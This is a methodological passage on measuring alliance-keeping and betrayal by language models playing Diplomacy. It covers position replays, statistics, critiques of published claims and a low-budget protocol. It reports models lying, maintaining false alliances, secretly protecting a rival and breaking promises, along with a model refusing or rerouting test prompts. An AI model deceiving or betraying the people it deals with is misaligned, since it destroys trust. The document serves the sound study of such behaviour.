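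Picking positions by hand or by model is still useful for finding failures. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) had a language model choose the points in customer service conversations where a different reply from the customer would change the agent's behavior most. Twelve complete conversations per task exposed 13.6 failures per 100,000 tokens, while eight complete conversations and four branches exposed 16.2. A Diplomacy team could use the same approach to find out whether a model ever breaks a certain kind of pact, but not how often. The positions saved for detecting model changes are also unsuitable for estimating rates, because changes are easiest to detect where the model's decision is nearly a coin toss.

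Existing games can supply a wide range of positions. In their 2025 work on negotiation tactics, Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 negotiation phases from the early, middle and late stages of games between people, and had models reply to the last message in each. This sample covers far more situations than a single custom position, but they all come from human play, and similar ones might rarely arise in a game between language models.

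### What a single phase leaves out

Replaying one phase cannot show how trust grows over years or how other powers respond to a betrayal. In the game described earlier, Kimi-K2 as France demanded concessions from Italy in Fall 1906 and invaded in Spring 1908. Replaying the 1906 phase would show only hard bargaining, while replaying the 1908 phase could show how often France invades, but not whether Italy retaliates or Germany stops trusting France. Running all four movement phases from Fall 1906 to Spring 1908 would capture the whole episode and use about 1/20 as many tokens as a full game.

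Replays can also place a model in positions it would never have reached. Gonuguntla let a second model take over coding tasks 30% of the way through. The new model's first action differed from the logged one in about three-quarters of cases, compared with 6% to 35% when the original model continued. A model that keeps its promises to Italy might never face the 1908 position that Kimi-K2 created. A new model playing France would also receive Kimi-K2's saved diary as its own and might continue the plans and grudges in it.

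Some evidence suggests that borrowed histories do limited harm. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off at a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next reply. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted rates of misbehavior correlated strongly with the rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Most of the largest errors came from technical differences between the test and the live system. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

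An error of a factor of 2.5 is small enough for ranking rare failures in a chatbot, but it is the difference between a betrayal rate of 20% and one of 50%. The old and new models were also closely related, and the test covered only one reply at a time, so the error could be larger when one company's model takes over a position with alliances that another company's model formed.

A Diplomacy team can measure this error by drawing half the positions from model A's games and half from model B's, then having both models play all of them. If model A betrays its allies much more often in its own positions than in B's, the source of the positions matters, and the team should report the two sets separately.

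### Replays first, then full games

A team with a small budget does best to look for an effect with replays and confirm it with a smaller number of full games. Suppose the team suspects that the line "Expand aggressively" makes France attack its allies more often. It plays a few full games to collect positions, samples 40 of them, and replays each one ten times with the line and ten times without it. The 800 replays use about as many tokens as ten full games.

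Because both prompts face the same positions, much of the variation between positions cancels out. With a within-position variance of 0.2 and an effect that varies by 7 points between positions, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points. The team would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 9 points.

If the replays show a difference, the team writes down one prediction, such as a lower betrayal rate without the line, and tests it in new full games. These games may show effects that replays cannot. For example, without the line, France might expand more slowly, lose territory to its neighbors and break its promises in desperation.

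Twenty games per prompt are often too few to detect a difference of this size, so a result that is not statistically significant does not refute the replay result. If the interval from the full games includes both zero and the replay estimate, the team can report an effect on single decisions and state that the effect on whole games is unknown. If the interval excludes the replay estimate, the effect probably weakens or reverses over a game, and any claim about how the model plays should rest on the full games.

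### Shorter games and cheaper opponents

A team can also make full games cheaper by shortening them, but this limits what it can conclude. Games that stop at the end of 1907 have 14 movement phases instead of 50 and leave out the late game, when the remaining powers are large and an ally is often the only source of new centers. Models may also behave differently as a game goes on. Duffy and colleagues measured how aggressive messages were in 20 games per model and found that Qwen3 became more aggressive over time, while Kimi-K2 started high and leveled off. A short game could therefore make the two models look more different than they are.

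The cut-off year can also change behavior. The template that Duffy and colleagues print states when the game ends, so a model may reason in the last season that nobody can retaliate. In Softmax's league, each power's score at the turn limit is its share of the supply centers, which gives players a reason to take a center from an ally on the last turn. A team that shortens its games should report the betrayal rate for the final year separately.

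Cutting negotiation from three rounds to one halves the message and order calls in each phase, from 28 to 14. But the powers write simultaneously, so with one round no power can reply to a proposal before orders are due. The judge would then record more offers and fewer agreements.

Using cheap opponents saves the most money, but it limits a study's claims to behavior toward weak players. Kimi-K2 bullied Devstral-Small but gave way to o3, and even passed on information about Italy's plans while o3 was eliminating Kimi-K2. A team that can afford a few games against strong opponents can replay positions from those games to check whether its results hold there too.

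## Judging published claims about alliance and betrayal

Most people meet these experiments as one sentence in a post or headline, such as "o3 is a schemer" or "Claude never betrays an ally". A reviewer has to judge how strong the claim is and whether the evidence supports it. The table sorts claims into four levels of strength.

| Claim | Example | What the evidence must include | What often goes wrong |
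|---|---|---|---|
| Event: "this happened once" | France attacked Italy in 1908 after promising not to | A complete log, with every message, raw reply and order, and whether the model or the harness wrote each order | A default hold looks like a broken promise |
| Tendency: "this model tends to do this in this set-up" | Playing France, model A breaks about half its promises | The exact model version and prompts, a number of games fixed in advance, an interval calculated from whole games, and a measure checked against human labels | A few highlights stand in for a rate |
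| Comparison: "model A does it more than model B" | A breaks more neutrality promises than B | The same harness, power and opponents, alternated games, equally tuned prompts, the judge's accuracy for each model, and a threshold corrected for the number of comparisons | An update or a better prompt causes the gap |
| Trait: "this is what the model is like" | A is treacherous | The same result with several harnesses, prompts, opponents and powers | The result depends on one prompt or one seat |

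The strength of a claim is usually clear from its wording. "Broke its promise" describes an event, a percentage describes a tendency, "more than" makes a comparison, and "is treacherous" describes a trait. If the evidence is too weak for the claim, the authors can often keep the finding by rewording it as a weaker claim. Verbs such as "refused" and "schemed" need extra care because they attribute a plan to the model. Orders can't show that the model had a plan, but a private record written before the talks, like the one Shi and colleagues collected, is some evidence of one.

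### Every's games of June 2025

When Every launched its public games in June 2025, it made several claims about the models' character. According to the subtitle of Duffy's article in Every, the best models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray their fellow players". Every (2025) wrote in its newsletter that OpenAI's o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns, while Anthropic's Claude models preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat. Every went further in its launch post on Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products, writing that Claude Opus 4 "refused to betray anyone", even when it was losing.

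Some of these claims describe events specifically enough to check. According to Every, in one game o3 led a coalition against Germany when Gemini 2.5 Pro looked likely to win, secretly protected Germany from elimination, and then took the victory itself. The game's messages and orders would show whether o3 called for the coalition and then held back. It is harder to establish whether o3 planned the whole maneuver, because the main evidence would be a diary the model wrote itself.

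The claim about Claude Opus 4 describes a tendency, so the number of games matters, and Every's figures differ. Duffy's article reports 15 runs, the newsletter "dozens of games", and the launch post "countless games". In total, 18 models took part across the games. Fifteen games have 105 seats, or just under six per model on average. If Opus 4 played six games and betrayed nobody, the 95% upper bound on how often it betrays an ally would still be 39% of games. Three dozen games would give it about 14 seats and, still with no betrayals, lower the bound to 19%.

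The phrase "even when losing" shrinks the sample further, because it limits the claim to games Opus 4 was losing. With four such games, the bound is 53%.

A model's peaceful record with its allies should also be compared with how it treats its enemies. A power that mostly orders its units to hold rarely attacks anyone, and some models in the later benchmark held more than half the time with the baseline prompts. If Opus 4 attacked powers it had no pact with and spared those it did, that would be evidence of loyalty, but if it rarely attacked anyone, it would be better described as passive.

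No betrayal rates have been published for either side of the comparison between o3 and Claude. Duffy and colleagues later gave rates for four models, but not for o3 or any Claude model.

The published figures allow a rough check of whether betrayal goes with success. The rank correlation between betrayal rate and Game Score is only 0.2 across the four models, which are too few to confirm or reject a link.

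Other publications then described these tendencies as traits. Xataka On's *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, and Other AI Models Play a Strategy Game* claims that the games revealed the models' "algorithmic personalities" and describes Claude Opus 4 as a self-destructive pacifist. It also changes the newsletter's report that o3, playing Italy, deceived the other powers for more than 40 game years, which is over 80 movement phases, to more than 40 turns.

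Every's own observations are evidence against fixed personalities. Every reported that DeepSeek's R1 often changed personality depending on the country it played. R1 opened one game with the threat "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight", which Duffy called unprompted. But the baseline prompts that Duffy and colleagues published two months later include an instruction for every power to expand aggressively. If the June games used similar wording, the threat was less spontaneous than Duffy's description suggests.

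### What small showcases are good for

One logged game is enough to prove that a behavior is possible. If o3 really did protect Germany while leading the coalition against it, then a commercial model can do this with ordinary prompts. One game is also enough to refute a claim that a model never does something.

Small showcases are good for finding unexpected behavior. If each of the 105 seats in 15 games had an independent 5% chance of producing some striking deception, there would be a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one example. A 50% chance per seat would also produce plenty of examples, so a selection of highlights is weak evidence of how often deception happens.

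Showcases also suggest hypotheses that a team can test cheaply. One is that R1's behavior changes with the country it plays. DeepSeek has released the model's weights, so a team could run R1 on its own server, give it each of the seven powers in turn, and measure how much its threats and broken promises vary. Another hypothesis comes from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that wrote 300-word messages as England and, in Every's view, was eliminated early because it overthought. Replays with and without a limit on message length would show whether long messages make its neighbors more hostile.

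### The September 2026 post

In September 2026 a social-media post made nearly the opposite claim about Claude. It reported that Claude models lie and betray in Diplomacy more than any other family, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the strongest player without doing so. No benchmark page has been found that gives the post's design, game count or definition of betrayal, so the post alone is not enough to accept or dismiss the claim.

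CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a similarly named public ranking, doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or any measure of betrayal. It lists scores for 15 models, led by Gemini 3 Pro at 60% and o3 at 58%, with Claude Opus 4.5 fourth at 57%. CodeSOTA labels the score only "performance", gives no number of games, and uses the best public result for each model. Using the best result favors models with many results, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

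If a benchmark page does appear, a reviewer can split the post into three claims and check each one.

The claim compares model families, so its sample size is the number of models tested in each family, not the number of games. A hundred games with one Claude model would be good evidence about that model but weak evidence about the family. To support the claim, the benchmark would need several models per company, chosen by a stated rule. Even if five families behaved exactly alike, Claude would top the list one time in five by chance.

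The claim that GPT-6 Astra does not lie or betray is about a tendency, which is hard to establish. Even if Astra betrays no one in twenty games, it could plausibly do so in up to 14% of games. The claim also depends on whether Astra made as many promises as the other models, since a model that makes fewer promises has fewer to break.

In the 2025 benchmark, 20 games per model were too few to separate the top six. To judge the claim that Astra is strongest, a reviewer therefore needs the margin and its uncertainty interval as well as the rank.

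The result of Patel's Blood on the Clocktower benchmark is easier to judge because its design is public. Readers can weigh Astra's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 against the number of games and the make-up of the teams. That result can't confirm the September post, though, because a model can be very good at lying and still rarely do it. Evil players in Clocktower have to lie to win, so the game tests how well a model lies. Diplomacy players can choose to be honest, and the post is about how often models lie when they have that choice.

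"Claude" can also be an ambiguous label. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, independent testers found in 2026 that Claude Fable 5 refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The testers could not easily tell which model had answered. Whether Diplomacy prompts trigger this rerouting is unknown, but a claim about Fable 5 should include the share of calls that another model answered.

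### Four explanations for the reversal

Claude appears as the pacifist in 2025 and the worst traitor in 2026, while OpenAI's models appear to move the other way. Both headlines may be true, and at least four explanations fit them.

Newer Claude models may play differently from Claude Opus 4. Nobody can compare them directly any more, because Anthropic retired Opus 4 in June 2026. But if Every kept the full prompts from its 2025 games, a team could collect every position in which Opus 4 had promised peace to a neighbor and could have attacked it, then send those prompts to a current Claude model. If the current model attacked in many positions where Opus 4 had kept the peace, that would be good evidence of a change, since the prompts would be identical. The team should include any positions where Opus 4 did attack, because dropping them would make the old model look more loyal than it was.

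**The harness or the prompt changed.** Every's games allowed five messages per phase and could run past 1941, whereas benchmark games stop in 1925. A later team could have used other limits and a more aggressive prompt. Duffy and colleagues cut one model's share of holds by more than half by rewriting the prompt, and Every argued in August 2025 that coaching can dramatically raise any model's performance.

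Game length alone can reverse a ranking of models, as it did in *So Long Sucker*. In short games of about 17 turns, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B won 67% and Gemini 3 Flash won 9%. In games of about 54 turns, GPT-OSS won 10% and Gemini won 90%. These are win rates, but a harness setting that affects them this much could also affect betrayal.

The mix of opponents is also part of the set-up. Shi and colleagues found that in mixed groups some models treated public announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting payoff gap reached 5 points, appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. A Claude model could therefore keep its promises when playing copies of itself but break them with neighbors that ignore theirs.

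A team could test this explanation by running the same current models under both set-ups. If Claude's betrayal rate is high in one and low in the other, the set-up accounts for much of the reversal. If the rate is high in both, the set-up is not the main cause.

**The definition changed.** In a master's thesis on deception among groups of language models, Shi (2026) describes evaluations scattered across subfields that share neither benchmarks nor vocabulary. The invented figures below, for an average game by each of two models, show how this can change a ranking.

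| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Promises made | 40 | 10 |
| Promises broken | 8 | 3 |
| Share of promises broken | 20% | 30% |
| Invasions of an ally | 0 | 3 |

Model A broke eight promises of support by leaving its armies at home, while model B invaded its allies three times. A team that counts broken promises per game will report that A betrays more than twice as often as B. A team that divides by the number of promises will report that B is worse. A team that counts only invasions will report that A betrayed nobody.

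This is a realistic problem for Claude. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice held instead of supporting Germany in the May 2025 game, its orders were compatible with a preference for peace, but a scorer who counts broken promises would record two betrayals. Anyone with the logs of both experiments can test this explanation without running new games, by scoring each experiment with both definitions and checking whether the reversal remains.

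**Chance could have produced the difference.** Suppose Opus 4 betrayed nobody in six games and a newer Claude model betrayed an ally in three of its six. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.18, so two equally loyal models could easily produce that result. The newer model would have to betray an ally in at least five of its six games for p to fall below 0.05. Running more games with the newer model would give a more precise estimate of its betrayal rate, but no more games can be added to the Opus 4 sample.

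Several of these explanations could be true at once. The models changed between June 2025 and September 2026, and the harness, prompt, opponents and scoring may also have changed. The headlines alone don't show which of these changes caused the results to differ. Rescoring the old logs is the cheapest first test, followed by replaying the old positions. Running new full games under both set-ups costs the most.

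### A minimum protocol for a small budget

A small team can make one sound comparison between two models if it keeps the question narrow. The protocol below has the tested model play France against six copies of Devstral-Small running on the team's own machine.

1. **Write down one claim.** For example: "Playing France, model A breaks a larger share of its neutrality promises than model B." The team records the plan in a public registry before the main run, along with the number of games and the rules for excluding any.
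2. **Test the harness with free models.** The team plays one game with Devstral-Small in all seven seats on a deterministic server, repeats it with the same seeds and compares the logs. It then freezes the prompts and saves the hashes of the templates and of five complete prompts.
3. **Play three trial games per model.** These show how many tokens each model uses, how often its orders fail, whether its replies arrive in time, and roughly how much its betrayal rate varies between games. Any changes to the prompts happen here, and the trial games stay out of the results.
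4. **Play 20 games per model, alternating between the two.** The models run at their default temperature, with the effort setting written into each request. The harness logs every call and pauses if the provider fails.
5. **Check for silent changes.** The team sends five saved positions 20 times each before the first game, halfway through and after the last. This catches a shift of about 19 points in the attack rate.
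6. **Label promises by hand.** For each model, people label about 100 kept and 100 broken promises, which leaves an uncertainty of about five points from the judge's errors. At two minutes per promise, both models together take about 13 hours.
7. **Test the wording.** The team draws 40 positions in which France has promised peace to a neighbor. It asks for France's orders ten times with the original prompt and ten times with a paraphrase. This detects an effect of about nine points on the attack rate.
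8. **Publish the whole record.** That includes the code version, the logs, the human labels, the result of every game and the smallest gap that the experiment could have detected.

Roughly 20 games per model are enough to detect a difference on neutrality promises as large as the one between Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the betrayal rate over all promises, the same number of games is enough to detect a gap of about 15 percentage points if the correlation between promises in the same game is 0.1, or about 24 if it is 0.3.

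The costs below use the same GPT-5.6 Sol prices and token counts as the earlier estimates for full games.

| Part | Amount per model | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| Trial games | 3 games | $41–$93 |
| Main games | 20 games | $270–$620 |
| Checks for silent changes | 300 answers | $16–$37 |
| Replays with a paraphrase | 800 answers | $43–$99 |
| Total | | $370–$849 |

Running two models at that price therefore costs about $740 to $1,700, plus the judge's calls. GPT-6 Astra would cost about two and a half times as much per model.

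If that is too expensive, the team should drop one of the models before it cuts the number of games. Twenty games with one model can still establish a tendency, but ten games with each of two models are usually too few to establish a tendency in either model or a difference between them. A hobbyist who can pay for only five games should claim only that particular events happened, and publish the logs. After five games without a betrayal, a betrayal rate of up to 45% is still plausible, but one well-documented betrayal gives the next team a position to replay.
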